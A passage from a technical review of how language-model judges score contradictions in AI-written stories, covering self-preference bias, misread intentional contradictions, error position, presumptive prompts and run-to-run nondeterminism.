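| All flagged stories | 27.5% | 32.5% |

The judge's own model appears five percentage points more consistent than the other model, although the self-preference ratio is only 50 / 40 = 1.25. The judge's own model could write contradictions into 61% of its stories and still get the same consistency score as the other model.

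A larger benchmark makes this mistake look more convincing. With 200 stories per model, the judge would flag about 55 stories from one model and 65 from the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 2,000 stories per model, it would flag about 550 and 650, and the 95% interval for the difference would run from 2.2 to 7.8 percentage points. Correcting the flag rates statistically doesn't help if the correction uses the same recall for both models. With an average recall of 55%, the corrected estimates would be 45% and 55%, which doubles the gap.

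If contradictions are rare, a difference in false-alarm rates can matter more than a difference in recall. If 5% of stories contain a contradiction, the recall figures above produce a gap of half a percentage point in the share of stories flagged. If the judge also wrongly flagged 4% of its own model's consistent stories but 5% of other models', the gap would grow by almost another percentage point.

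### Proposed causes

One proposed cause is that judges recognize their own text. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that a model's preference for its own news summaries correlated with its ability to identify them. Pombal and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked nine open models which outputs were their own. On programming tasks, the self-preference ratio was 1.88 for outputs the judges recognized and 0.72 for those they didn't. This doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference, since a judge might also attribute a text to itself because it rates the text highly.

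Judges may also favour their own model's text because its wording is familiar. A text has low perplexity for a language model when the model gives each token a high probability, as it usually does for text it wrote itself. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri found in 2024 that judges rated low-perplexity answers more highly than people did. However, familiarity doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. When Pombal and colleagues compared only the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity, the ratio was still 1.48 on programming tasks, though only 1.03 on medical answers.

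A model judging its own story may miss a contradiction because the text is familiar to it. If it writes that Ada, who never learned to swim, swims to the lighthouse, that sentence was probably a natural continuation for the model, which may then fail to flag it as a judge. But in tests with two Qwen models, Li and colleagues found that errors tended to occur where the writing model was less certain about the next token. Contradictions may therefore be less familiar than the rest of the story, even to the model that wrote them.

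A judge can also favour models trained on its output, an effect that Li, Sun and others (2025) named preference leakage. This could happen even between models from different companies, since developers often train on text from other models and rarely publish the details. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond the Surface* that training two different models on the same data reduced self-preference in both, possibly because their answers became more alike.

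A judge can also miss errors in its own model's stories without preferring those stories. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, judges were especially likely to favour their own wrong answers on tasks they had done badly. A model that loses track, while writing, of the fact that Ada can't swim may lose track of it again while judging. It would miss the same mistake in another model's story, but its own stories probably contain more mistakes of this kind. Its recall would therefore be lower on its own stories, even if it treated every error the same way regardless of the author.

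### Evidence from checking one criterion at a time

The study by Pombal and colleagues is the closest to error-flagging, because the judge decides whether a text meets one specific criterion instead of giving an overall rating. Twelve models served as both writers and judges. Two of the benchmarks have criteria that a program can check:

- IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas".
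- LiveCodeBench has programming problems. The researchers used 177 of them, with 5,685 tests that the code should pass.

The ratios below show how much more often a judge wrongly passed a failed criterion when the output came from its own model, or from another model in its family.

| Judge | Instructions, own output | Code, own output | Code, same family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 11.91 |
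| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 8.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 1.62 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 1.20 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.18 |

On instructions, only Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B had ratios clearly above 1 for their own output. The 95% interval for GPT-5 runs from 0.48 to 2.53, so it could strongly favour its own output or strongly disfavour it. On code, eight of the twelve judges had ratios clearly above 1.

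GPT-5's ratio of 20 is less dramatic than it sounds, because it can have missed at most 5% of the failed tests in unrelated models' code, even if it missed every one in its own. The mistakes in GPT-5's code may also be harder to spot than those in weaker models' code. To check this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the outputs by how often all twelve judges assessed them correctly. GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups and 0 in the easiest one. Difficulty therefore explains part of the effect, but probably not all of it.

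A third benchmark, HealthBench, uses criteria for medical conversations, and some of the criteria are subjective. The researchers took the majority verdict of five models as the reference. After adjusting for GPT-5's general leniency, they found that it gave itself about 4 extra points on a 100-point scale compared with that reference. The two Llama judges were stricter with their own answers, with ratios below 1 (0.71 and 0.80).

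Self-preference on HealthBench was stronger for criteria that describe a fault, such as being too verbose. This suggests that a story judge, which looks only for faults, could be more vulnerable than a judge that looks for merits. However, bias was comparatively low for criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify. Checking whether a story gives a character two different eye colours is probably more like checking those criteria than judging tone.

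### Difficult examples as an alternative explanation

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) raises the main objection. Many studies ask a judge to choose between its own wrong answer and another model's correct one, and count a vote for the wrong answer as self-preference. But a judge that can't solve the problem may pick the wrong answer whoever wrote it.

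One study replaced the judge's own wrong answer with a wrong answer from a different model and kept the correct answer the same. It measured self-preference as the extra probability that the judge gave to its own wrong answer compared with the other model's. Across 37,448 comparisons, 10.4% of the originally measured self-preference remained, and about half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant.

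The remainder varied widely between models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 62%, 19 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. On a reading-comprehension test, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers almost 8 points less than it gave other models' wrong answers.

Roytburg and colleagues also repeated the news-summary experiment by Panickssery and colleagues. GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries a probability of 47% to 49%, but it gave other models' inferior summaries probabilities 18 to 23 percentage points higher. This weakens some of the best-known evidence for self-preference, although another language model, GPT-5, decided which summaries were inferior.

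The objection applies less to Pombal and colleagues' study, because its ratio compares a judge's errors on its own text with its errors on other text. In a stricter test on HealthBench, they considered only criteria that both GPT-5 and one other model had failed. GPT-5 still judged its own responses more leniently, with a ratio of 1.30 when the other model was GPT-oss-120B and 1.46 when it was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

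Unequal difficulty is a problem for a story benchmark even without self-preference. If a strong writer makes fewer obvious mistakes, the contradictions that remain in its stories will be harder to find. Any judge will then miss a larger share of them, which will make the writer's score look too good. Using a judge from another company would not fix this.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, also controlled for quality. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and two other models scored the answers on a 10-point scale. Pairs of answers scored within 0.25 points counted as equally good. For each judge, the researchers measured how often it chose its own answer from such pairs, then subtracted a baseline calculated from comparisons that didn't include its answers. More capable models often showed more self-preference.

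*Beyond the Surface*, by contrast, found less self-preference in a larger model. It measured self-preference as the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate three outside models give them. The difference was 41.7 percentage points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter model. The studies used different models and measures, but together they suggest that choosing a large or capable judge isn't a reliable way to avoid self-preference.

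Both methods depend on other models to measure quality. Yang and colleagues had three experts check a set of deliberately difficult cases, and the experts' grouping matched the automatic one for 79.8% of pairs, so some pairs counted as equal probably weren't.

### Hidden names and explicit labels

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to fiction, though its judges rated selections of story elements rather than stories. Ten models each made 30 selections, choosing 20 elements each time from a list of 200 one-sentence descriptions of events, characters, settings and styles. All ten models then rated the 300 selections on a seven-point scale. Every model chose from the same sentences, so none could recognize its own wording. The selections still differed enough for a simple classifier to identify which model had made them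 in 50.7% of cases, compared with 10% by chance.

When the judges didn't know who had made a selection, seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average ratings than those of others. Most of this difference came from the quality of the selections. Kimi K2.6, for example, rated its own selections 1.09 points higher than those of others, but almost every other judge rated them highly too. The average self-preference was 0.003 points (95% interval −0.05 to 0.06) after the researchers controlled for quality and strictness and left out two judges that placed at least 81% of their ratings for each criterion on two adjacent scores. A statistical model that included all ten judges and allowed the effect to differ between them also showed no significant average effect, but the effect varied substantially from judge to judge.

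Then they added labels, some of them false, saying who had made each selection. Judges rated the same selection 0.29 to 0.57 points higher, depending on the criterion, when the prompt called it "your own selection" than when it called it the work of "another language model". All ten judges favoured selections labelled as their own, and who had really made the selection had no significant effect on the ratings.

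Judges can still favour their own answers when the author is hidden. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from doctors, then rank all eight answers to each question with the names removed. The researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26). Answer quality can't explain this difference, because all the judges ranked the same text.

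Differences in standards between models could explain some of a judge's preference for stories by its own model. If a model favours short answers, it will probably write short answers and rank them highly, even if it can't tell who wrote them. This should matter less for contradictions in a story, where there is usually less room for taste, but it could still affect borderline cases, such as whether an unmentioned walk from the kitchen to the garden counts as an error.

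Revealing the model names slightly reduced self-preference in this study, by 0.094 places, whereas the labels in the story-element study had a clear effect. This is possibly because the label "your own selection" directly identifies the judge's own choice, while a list of eight model names requires the judge to know which model it is.

### Family ties in story benchmarks

These experiments cover instructions, code, medical answers and story elements. None tests whether a model misses more contradictions in its own fiction, so they can show only that the risk is plausible.

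ConStory-Bench's judge, o4-mini, and its top-ranked model, GPT-5, are both from OpenAI. GPT-5 has 0.113 errors per 10,000 words, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is second with 0.305. But OpenAI's GPT-4o ranks 12th of the 21 models and systems in the main results, with 0.711.

GPT-5's lead could be real. If GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were equally consistent and every flag were correct, this gap would mean that o4-mini caught only about 20% of the inconsistencies in GPT-5's stories, assuming it caught 55% of those in Gemini's. It would then have missed about 80% in GPT-5's stories and 45% in Gemini's, a self-preference ratio of about 1.8. The 55% comes from stories by a Qwen model, and Li and colleagues' test with planted errors included no stories by GPT-5 or Gemini.

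The closest match to this pairing in the study by Pombal and colleagues is GPT-oss-120B, a smaller OpenAI model, judging GPT-5. Its ratio was 1.50 on instructions (95% interval 1.00 to 2.16), 1.10 on medical answers and 8.95 on code. At a ratio of 1.50, o4-mini's recall on GPT-5's stories would be 32.5%. If recall were equal across models, GPT-5 would have about 0.19 errors per 10,000 words and would still rank first. The tasks are too different for this to be an estimate, but a moderate bias could exaggerate GPT-5's lead without being the reason it ranks first.

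In *Shared Worlds, Private Minds*, human readers checked 36 stories by GPT-5. They confirmed 0.096 errors per 10,000 words in the stories it wrote with access to the full text so far. This is close to o4-mini's figure, but it rests on a single confirmed error, and no one read comparable stories by Gemini.

GPT-4o's middling rank doesn't rule out favouritism, because the model might have ranked even lower without it. Its rank also depends on story length, since it made as few errors per story as GPT-5 but wrote much shorter stories. GPT-4o is also an older model, and its style could differ considerably from o4-mini's even though the same company made both.

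Li and colleagues also used o4-mini, the judge in ConStory-Bench, to turn existing stories into the benchmark's 2,000 writing prompts. Although all the models received the same prompts, this could favour OpenAI's models if they follow o4-mini's wording more easily, but no evidence shows whether they do.

In WSE-bench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro writes some of the stories and is also one of the three judges, which don't see the writers' names. Chen and colleagues report that its stories had the highest average score for richness, which measures how much a story develops, but that GPT-5.6 Sol's had the highest for consistency. These results don't prove that the judging was fair, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro could have scored its own stories too generously and still have lost to a more consistent writer.

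The majority vote limits how much one judge can change the result. If each of the three judges independently notices a contradiction 70% of the time, at least two notice it 78% of the time. If one judge's rate falls to 50% for its own stories, the majority's rate for those stories falls to 70%. The separate votes would also allow a direct test of whether DeepSeek-V4-Pro favours its own stories, by comparing how often it and the other two judges flag them with how often each flags other contestants' stories.

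Other story studies also used judges from the same family as a model they judged. In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, a Claude model flagged modern retellings by Claude 3.5 Haiku about half as often as those by GPT-4o mini. Haiku may have written more consistent retellings, and the study didn't have a judge from another family read them. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to judge stories by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. For most models, that judge reported a far higher error density than o4-mini did, so a judge from the same family isn't necessarily lenient.

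The risk is smaller when researchers compare writing systems that use the same model. In the 36-story check, for example, any preference for GPT-5's wording should affect all three systems about equally.

### Remedies

A story judge doesn't need the writer's name, so the prompt can leave it out. The prompt should also avoid phrases such as "your story" or "a story by another model", because such labels affect judgements of story elements. Hiding who wrote the story could be difficult when a model checks its own draft in the same conversation, because the context already shows it. Starting a new conversation with only the story removes that information. These measures don't remove wording that is familiar to the judge or weaknesses it shares with the writer.

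Paraphrasing answers can reduce a judge's preference for familiar wording. *Beyond the Surface* used DeepSeek-V3 to rewrite the answers of two competing models in the same style. This reduced self-preference from 18.7% to 7.2% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 3.3% to 1.4% for the 70B version. The researchers checked that the rewriting had little effect on the answers' meaning.

Even small changes from paraphrasing may be too much for a consistency test, because a single changed word can remove or create a contradiction. Models tend to correct mistakes when they copy text, so a paraphraser might fix a character's inconsistent eye colour. It would also erase differences in style that ConStory-Checker is supposed to flag. The judge's quotations would no longer match the original story, although numbering the sentences could solve this. Paraphrasing is better suited to an experiment than to routine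 scoring. Researchers could plant contradictions, paraphrase the stories, confirm that the contradictions remain, and measure whether the judge's recall rises more on its own model's stories than on others.

Using a judge from a different model family than the writer avoids the most direct link between them. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends reserving one family for judging and keeping it out of the systems under test, but warns that overlapping training data may leave some bias. A large benchmark such as ConStory-Bench also leaves few families available as judges, because it tests models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Mistral and most major Chinese developers. A practical alternative is to have judges from several families read every story and to report each judge's results separately, so that readers can see, for example, whether GPT-5 leads only when an OpenAI model is the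 judge. Combining the verdicts in a panel also helps, although a majority vote across five families still had a ratio of 4.18 on GPT-5's code.

Changes to the prompt have had mixed results in reducing self-preference. Yang and colleagues had judges compare answers on separate aspects of quality instead of making one overall choice, which reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average. ConStory-Checker already divides its search into five categories, but nobody has measured whether this also reduces self-preference.

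More reasoning doesn't reliably reduce self-preference either. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* found that long reasoning before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues found inconsistent effects after controlling for difficulty. In Pombal and colleagues' study, setting Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning effort to low, medium or high raised its accuracy on instructions from 84% to 92%. Its self-preference ratio rose too, from 0.98 to about 1.6, although the intervals overlap.

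A direct test on fiction would use stories written by at least two models from different families and have each model judge all of them. If each judge's recall is lower on its own stories, a difference in difficulty between the sets of stories can't be the only cause, because the judges read the same errors. Detecting a difference between 50% and 60% recall with 80% probability takes about 390 errors per writer. At the rate of real errors that readers found in the 36-story check, that means about 2,800 stories per writer. With five planted errors per story, about 80 would be enough, but each model should write its own contradictions, because sentences inserted by a third model would lack the wording that the judge is supposed to find familiar.

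## Other systematic errors: genre conventions, intended contradictions and position in the text

Judges also make mistakes that don't depend on who wrote the story. For example, a judge can report a character's lie or a planned surprise as an error.

### Misread stories

Sclar and colleagues analysed the explanations that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave for their verdicts. They print eight examples but do not count how often each kind of mistake occurred.

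| Story | Reported error | Why it is not an error |
|---|---|---|
| A traveller's bear chases trolls out of Halvor's house. A year later, Halvor tells a troll that his "big cat" is still at home. | The bear was the traveller's. | Halvor is bluffing to keep the trolls away. |
| A merchant promises a poor woman food for many days in return for a pearl, then breaks his promise. | He was generous before. | He lied to get the pearl. |
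| A widow who has lost seven sons lives with her daughter and a young son, who later grows up. | All her sons were dead. | The story mentions the surviving son. |
| Palmer misses a meeting, and his tracks lead straight from his lodging to a haunted house. | The tracks should pass the meeting place. | He never went there. |
| A man heard about Sleeping Beauty from his father fifty years ago. | She has slept for a hundred years. | The father had heard the tale from the grandfather. |
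| A talking dog dies and later appears in court to save his master. | Nothing explains his return. | The dog had predicted it, and the tale is full of magic. |
| A buzzard may try on no suit of feathers more than once. He tries on several. | He broke the rule. | He wore each suit only once. |
| Angels must fetch a man with the same name as an oil dealer. They take Kungra. | Kungra is a different name. | The story never names the oil dealer. |

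In most of these cases, the judge had found the relevant passages but misunderstood how they fit together, so a more thorough search would not have helped. Four of the eight mistakes came from the version of Claude with a verifier, and the verifier had approved them.

The story about Halvor also contained a planted error. The family lays the table for the trolls as usual, but the trolls look puzzled when they don't find their feast. The judge missed this error, but its answer would still count towards its accuracy.

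Sclar and colleagues found that people rarely made such reasoning errors. The English students in their study mostly overlooked details, which fits the students' higher precision and lower recall. This difference makes people useful for checking a judge's flags, because they then have the relevant passages in view and do not have to remember the whole story.

### Newer models and knowledge of the real world

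GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both date from 2024. *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 1,000 stories averaging 601 words. In half of them, a character acts on knowledge they could not have, such as a stranger's name. Two people answered 50 questions for comparison.

| Judge | Correct stories passed | Flawed stories flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
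| GPT-4o | 92% | 10% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93% | 27% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88% | 48% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35% | 82% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% | 86% | 57% |
| Human readers | 82% | 70% | 76% |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro have similar accuracy but make opposite mistakes. Even two Claude models from the same generation are biased in different directions, so researchers can't assume that a new judge has its predecessor's bias.

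Another experiment gave readers of the flawed stories increasing amounts of help. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how much the sentences a reader names overlap with those that contain the error.

| Reader | No help | Both relevant events highlighted | Also told to consider what the character knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human readers | 0.61 | 0.86 | Not tested |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
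| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.61 |

The people scored close to full marks when passages were highlighted, which suggests that their mistakes came mainly from overlooking passages. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 improved more when told what kind of problem to look for. This supports ConStory-Checker's use of detailed categories, although a list of cues may also lead a judge to report passages that only resemble an error.

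Genre can cause both false alarms and missed errors. In the older study, Claude flagged the dog's return as an inconsistency even though the tale was full of magic. Yang and colleagues found slightly worse results for fantasy and mystery than for other genres, and suggest that models may accept real errors because almost anything seems possible in such settings. The stories in their test stated that the characters had no magic powers, so magic could not explain the errors.

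Genre conventions don't excuse every oddity in a fairy tale. In "Little Red Riding Hood", the wolf meets the girl in the forest but waits until she reaches her grandmother's house to eat her. Sclar and colleagues list this as a plot hole that the narrative theorist Marie-Laure Ryan considers impossible to explain away. It isn't a contradiction under the stricter definition used in this field, because no passage states that the wolf would have eaten her at once.

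A judge may also rely on its knowledge of the real world instead of the story's rules. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) studied models that check a text against its source. The errors they missed most often were additions that were true but absent from the source. When tested on false additions instead, the models detected 88.1% of them. A story judge could have the same weakness. If a story establishes that iron floats and an iron anchor later sinks, the judge may miss the contradiction because anchors normally sink.

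The newest models make far fewer mistakes on some error-detection tasks. In *MedPhysBench* (2026), a test of medical physics calculations, five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each found at least 96.7% of planted errors and wrongly flagged at most 4% of correct calculations. However, most of the planted errors were large, and a calculation has a definite answer, whereas judging Halvor's bluff requires understanding his motives. Six of the other seven models raised more false alarms when they saw the result without the working. A story judge that sees two quotations without the surrounding text could also raise more false alarms.

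### Contradictions that the author intends

Some contradictions in stories are intentional. Li and colleagues acknowledge that ConStory-Checker does not distinguish surprise endings or deliberately delayed information from errors. Its characterization prompt includes an instruction to extract passages in which characters forget relationships or remember events that the story never mentioned. Fiction writers use the same signs to show that a narrator is unreliable.

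Suppose Ada told her own story, beginning with "I never learned to swim" and ending with her usual summer swim to the lighthouse. The two statements still contradict each other, but the author may have included both to show that Ada can't be trusted. It's impossible to tell from those statements alone whether the contradiction is intended.

Brei, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying Unreliable Narrators with Large Language Models*, tested how well models recognize such narrators. Ten annotators with a background in English literature labelled 817 short first-person texts, including fiction, blog posts and hotel reviews. They looked for three forms of unreliability:

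- **Verbal signs**, such as hedging, admitted memory gaps or statements that contradict each other.
- **A conflicting view**, when another character contradicts the narrator, or the narrator describes past unreliable behaviour and shows no sign of having changed.
- **A familiar type of character**, namely a naive observer, a madman, a rogue or a clown.

The table shows the best average F1 score (0 to 100) that any of six language models achieved with any method, including training on labelled examples. The score weights every label equally, so random guessing would score at most about the figure in the third column.

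| Form | Possible labels | Random guessing | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal signs | 2 | 50 | 63.9 |
| Conflicting view | 3 | 33 | 35.8 |
| Type of character | 5 | 20 | 30.8 |

The annotators agreed with each other much better than this, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.71 to 0.75. The study tested older models, such as Llama 3.3 70B and o3-mini, on texts of up to 1,050 tokens, so the scores are weak evidence of how a current model would handle a whole story. Brei and colleagues also exclude narrators who lie deliberately. Even after recognizing an unreliable narrator, a judge still has to find any accidental mistakes by the author.

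A judge that stops reading too early can mistake delayed information for a contradiction. In the *Alien* example from *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, the narrator's remark that Dallas is "not on the bridge" suggests that his appearance in the doorway may have been a planned surprise. But the game ends once the judge confirms a conflict, so no explanation can follow. A judge of a finished story can read on but may still overlook the explanation, as the judges in Sclar and colleagues' study seem to have done.

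Other intended contradictions never receive an explanation. Sclar and colleagues mention a 1997 short story by the philosopher Graham Priest that deliberately defies logic. A judge could correctly report a contradiction in this story, but should not count it as a mistake by the author. By contrast, Dr Watson's war wound is in his arm in one Sherlock Holmes story and in his leg in another, which looks like an ordinary slip.

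A practical rule is to count a contradiction as an error unless the text gives a sign that it is deliberate, such as a character who notices it or a later scene that depends on it. Excusing every contradiction that might be intentional would make a benchmark useless, since almost any slip can be called a clue. The judge could report cases with such a sign separately, so that researchers can calculate the score with and without them. Showing the judge the original writing prompt would also help, since it may include a request for a twist or an unreliable narrator.

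### Position in the story

Li and colleagues report that contradictions mostly appear between 40% and 60% of the way through a story. But in their summary of seven error types, the average position of the contradiction is above 40% only for absolute time contradictions (48.9%) and quantitative mismatches (40.6%).

The judge sometimes labels the earlier passage as the contradiction, but the published distance between the passages makes it possible to correct for this. For any pair,

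later position = (fact position + contradiction position + distance) / 2

Subtracting the distance instead of adding it gives the earlier position. The formulas also work for averages, as long as all three cover the same records.

| Error type | Earlier passage | Later passage |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute time contradictions | 21% | 51% |
| Geographical contradictions | 14% | 45% |
| Quantitative mismatches | 20% | 44% |
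| Core rules violations | 20% | 43% |
| Memory contradictions | 17% | 43% |
| Nomenclature confusions | 16% | 40% |
| Perspective confusions | 11% | 15% |

Two random points in a text would lie at 33% and 67% on average, so the reported pairs are much earlier than random pairs would be, possibly because stories introduce most of their facts near the beginning. That explains the position of the earlier passage, but not fully that of the later one. If the fact is at 20% and the contradiction is equally likely to be anywhere after it, the contradiction will be at 60% on average. For the first six types in the table, it is at 40% to 51%.

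Writers may repeat names and descriptions most often soon after introducing them, which would put real contradictions earlier. But the judge may also detect contradictions less reliably in later text. In that case, the later passage should appear earlier, relative to story length, in long stories than in short ones. To test this, the next table uses the published positions for eight models, averaged over the six types other than perspective confusions.

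| Writing model | Average words per story | Later passage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 52% |
| Kimi K2 | 3,227 | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 3,724 | 46% |
| GLM-4.6 | 4,949 | 45% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | 5,424 | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5,584 | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 42% |
| GPT-5 | 9,050 | 43% |

In longer stories, the later passage of a contradiction tends to come at an earlier relative position, although the trend stops at about 5,500 words. A decline in the judge's attention could explain this, but the models also write differently, and some positions are based on very few errors. The published error rates imply only about five world-building errors in all of GPT-5's stories, for example. The stories themselves probably account for part of the pattern, because the later passage comes before the 60% point even in GPT-4o's short stories, which should be easy to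 read closely.

The judge does find some contradictions near the end. In GPT-5's stories, the later passage of an absolute time contradiction is on average 93% of the way through the story. The tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on very long stories suggest that a judge may be able to recognize a late contradiction and still leave it out of a long list of contradictions.

WSE-bench requires a verdict on every step, so its judges can't skip the later text as easily. Chen and colleagues found that the first contradiction appeared around step 10 of 20 on average. For the six most capable models, more than half of the first contradictions came after step 10, compared with 36.9% for the Qwen models. Any further contradictions in the same story would come later. Conflicts about identity and relationships tended to appear early, and those about world facts and characters' states later. These were interactive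 stories by other models, so the comparison doesn't prove that ConStory-Checker misses late errors.

Li and colleagues' test set could provide better evidence. If the positions of its 1,000 planted errors are known, researchers can compare the judge's recall for errors in the first and second halves of the stories.

### Prompts that presume an error

The instruction for each of the 19 error types in ConStory-Checker begins with "Extract sentences", which implies that the story contains that type of error. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* uses a more neutral prompt, "Is there a continuity error in the provided story?", and explicitly allows the answer "No".

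Studies of factual questions show that a presumption in the prompt can affect a model's answer. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) presented the same 25 falsehoods to Minerva-7B, a small language model, in five wordings. The model gave 18 wrong answers when the prompt took the falsehood for granted, and between one and four with each of the other wordings.

Reasoning doesn't reliably prevent this. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026), models with reasoning failed to challenge 37% to 70% of false claims when the question strongly presupposed them. The researchers read 240 responses in which two of the models supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the model had expressed uncertainty in its reasoning, and in most of those it then made small errors while assembling evidence for the claim. A story judge that presumes an error could similarly assemble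 evidence for a weak contradiction, but its prompt doesn't name a specific false claim, so the effect may be smaller.

The wording of ConStory-Checker's prompts doesn't force the judge to report an error in every story. The judge recorded an average of 0.09 errors per story for GPT-5, so at least 91% of those stories had no recorded errors. The prompts could still have caused some of the errors it did record, and with so few, even a small number of false alarms would matter.

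Examples in the prompt can also change how readily a judge reports errors. Sclar and colleagues added two examples, one story with an error and one without. The table shows how often each judge then flagged unaltered stories, calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

| Judge | Without examples | With two examples |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 66% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 20% | 9% |

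With examples in the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet also flagged more of the flawed stories (96% instead of 83%), but it located only slightly more of the planted errors (66% instead of 64%). In *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025), by contrast, GPT-4.1 flagged slightly fewer correct sentences in medical notes when the prompt included one example, and modestly fewer when it included ten.

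ConStory-Checker's prompts contain sample records of errors but no example of a story without errors. Researchers could test whether this affects what the judge flags by running it on the same published short stories with three versions of the prompts: the original, one with a question that allows "no", and one with an added example of an empty result. People would then need to check only the flags that differ between versions.

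## Repeat runs, panels of judges and statistical correction

A judge can also give different verdicts on the same story from one run to the next. Part of this variation comes from the temperature setting. But replies to the same prompt often differ even at temperature 0, where the program always picks the most probable token and so should always produce the same reply.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this variation between repeat runs mainly to rounding. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which they add them can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes requests from several users in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of addition. The batch size depends on how busy the service is.

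The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks first. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so the two replies can diverge. In a story judge, a single token can determine whether the list of contradictions ends or continues with another record. People who run an open model themselves can use software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, but users of a vendor's service cannot control this.

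### How much verdicts vary

In September 2026, Ayyagari measured the variation on three benchmarks of chatbot answers. Ten models each answered the prompts once. Four judges each assessed these answers ten times, at temperature 0 and without a change of model version. On two of the benchmarks, the judges compared each answer with a reference answer and chose the better one. The table shows how often two runs of the same judge disagreed about a comparison.

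| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | Not completed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

Most verdicts stayed the same across repeat runs. Gemini's verdicts varied on 12.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons, and on those, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. The true rates could be higher, because the service may have returned some stored replies instead of computing new ones. Haiku's low rate of change doesn't show that its verdicts are right, since a judge can make the same mistake in every run.

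How much the rankings changed between runs depended on the judge. Gemini put the same models in its top three in all ten runs, while more than half of all pairs of Sonnet 4.5 runs had different top threes. But most of the uncertainty about the ranking came from the limited number of prompts. On Arena-Hard, with Gemini as the judge, six of the nine pairs of neighbouring models were too close to separate, and there would still have been six if Gemini had given the same verdicts in every run.

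Ayyagari concludes that a gap between two models is within the noise if it is smaller than about 3 percentage points on Arena-Hard, which has 500 prompts, or 0.2 points on the ten-point scale of MT-Bench, which has 80. These thresholds apply only to those benchmarks and models, and no study has measured equivalent ones for a judge of fiction.

A short calculation shows when repeat runs are worthwhile. Suppose a judge flags a share *p* of *n* stories, two runs disagree about a story with probability *f*, and the judge reads each story *R* times. The standard error of the average flag rate is then

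√[(*p*(1 − *p*) − *f*/2 + *f*/(2*R*)) / *n*]

With 200 stories, 30% of them flagged and a 5% disagreement rate between runs, judging each story once gives the flagged rate a standard error of 3.2 percentage points. Judging each story five times lowers it to 3.1. Judging 400 stories once lowers it to 2.3 and takes less than half as many requests as five runs on 200, but it requires generating 200 more stories.

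Repeat runs are still useful for measuring how unstable the judge is, especially when a result depends on a few flags. At a 5% disagreement rate, two runs over 20 stories would differ on one story on average. In the *ConWriter* comparison of two sets of 20 stories, the judge seems to have flagged only one error in each set, so a single repeat could have reversed the result.

### Votes, medians and rotation

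Running several different judges can reduce mistakes that repeating one judge would leave in place. For yes-or-no verdicts, a panel usually takes a majority vote, as WSE-bench does for consistency. For numerical verdicts, it can take the median, which a judge that raises many false alarms affects less than the mean. If three judges count 1, 2 and 9 errors in a story, the median is 2 and the mean is 4.

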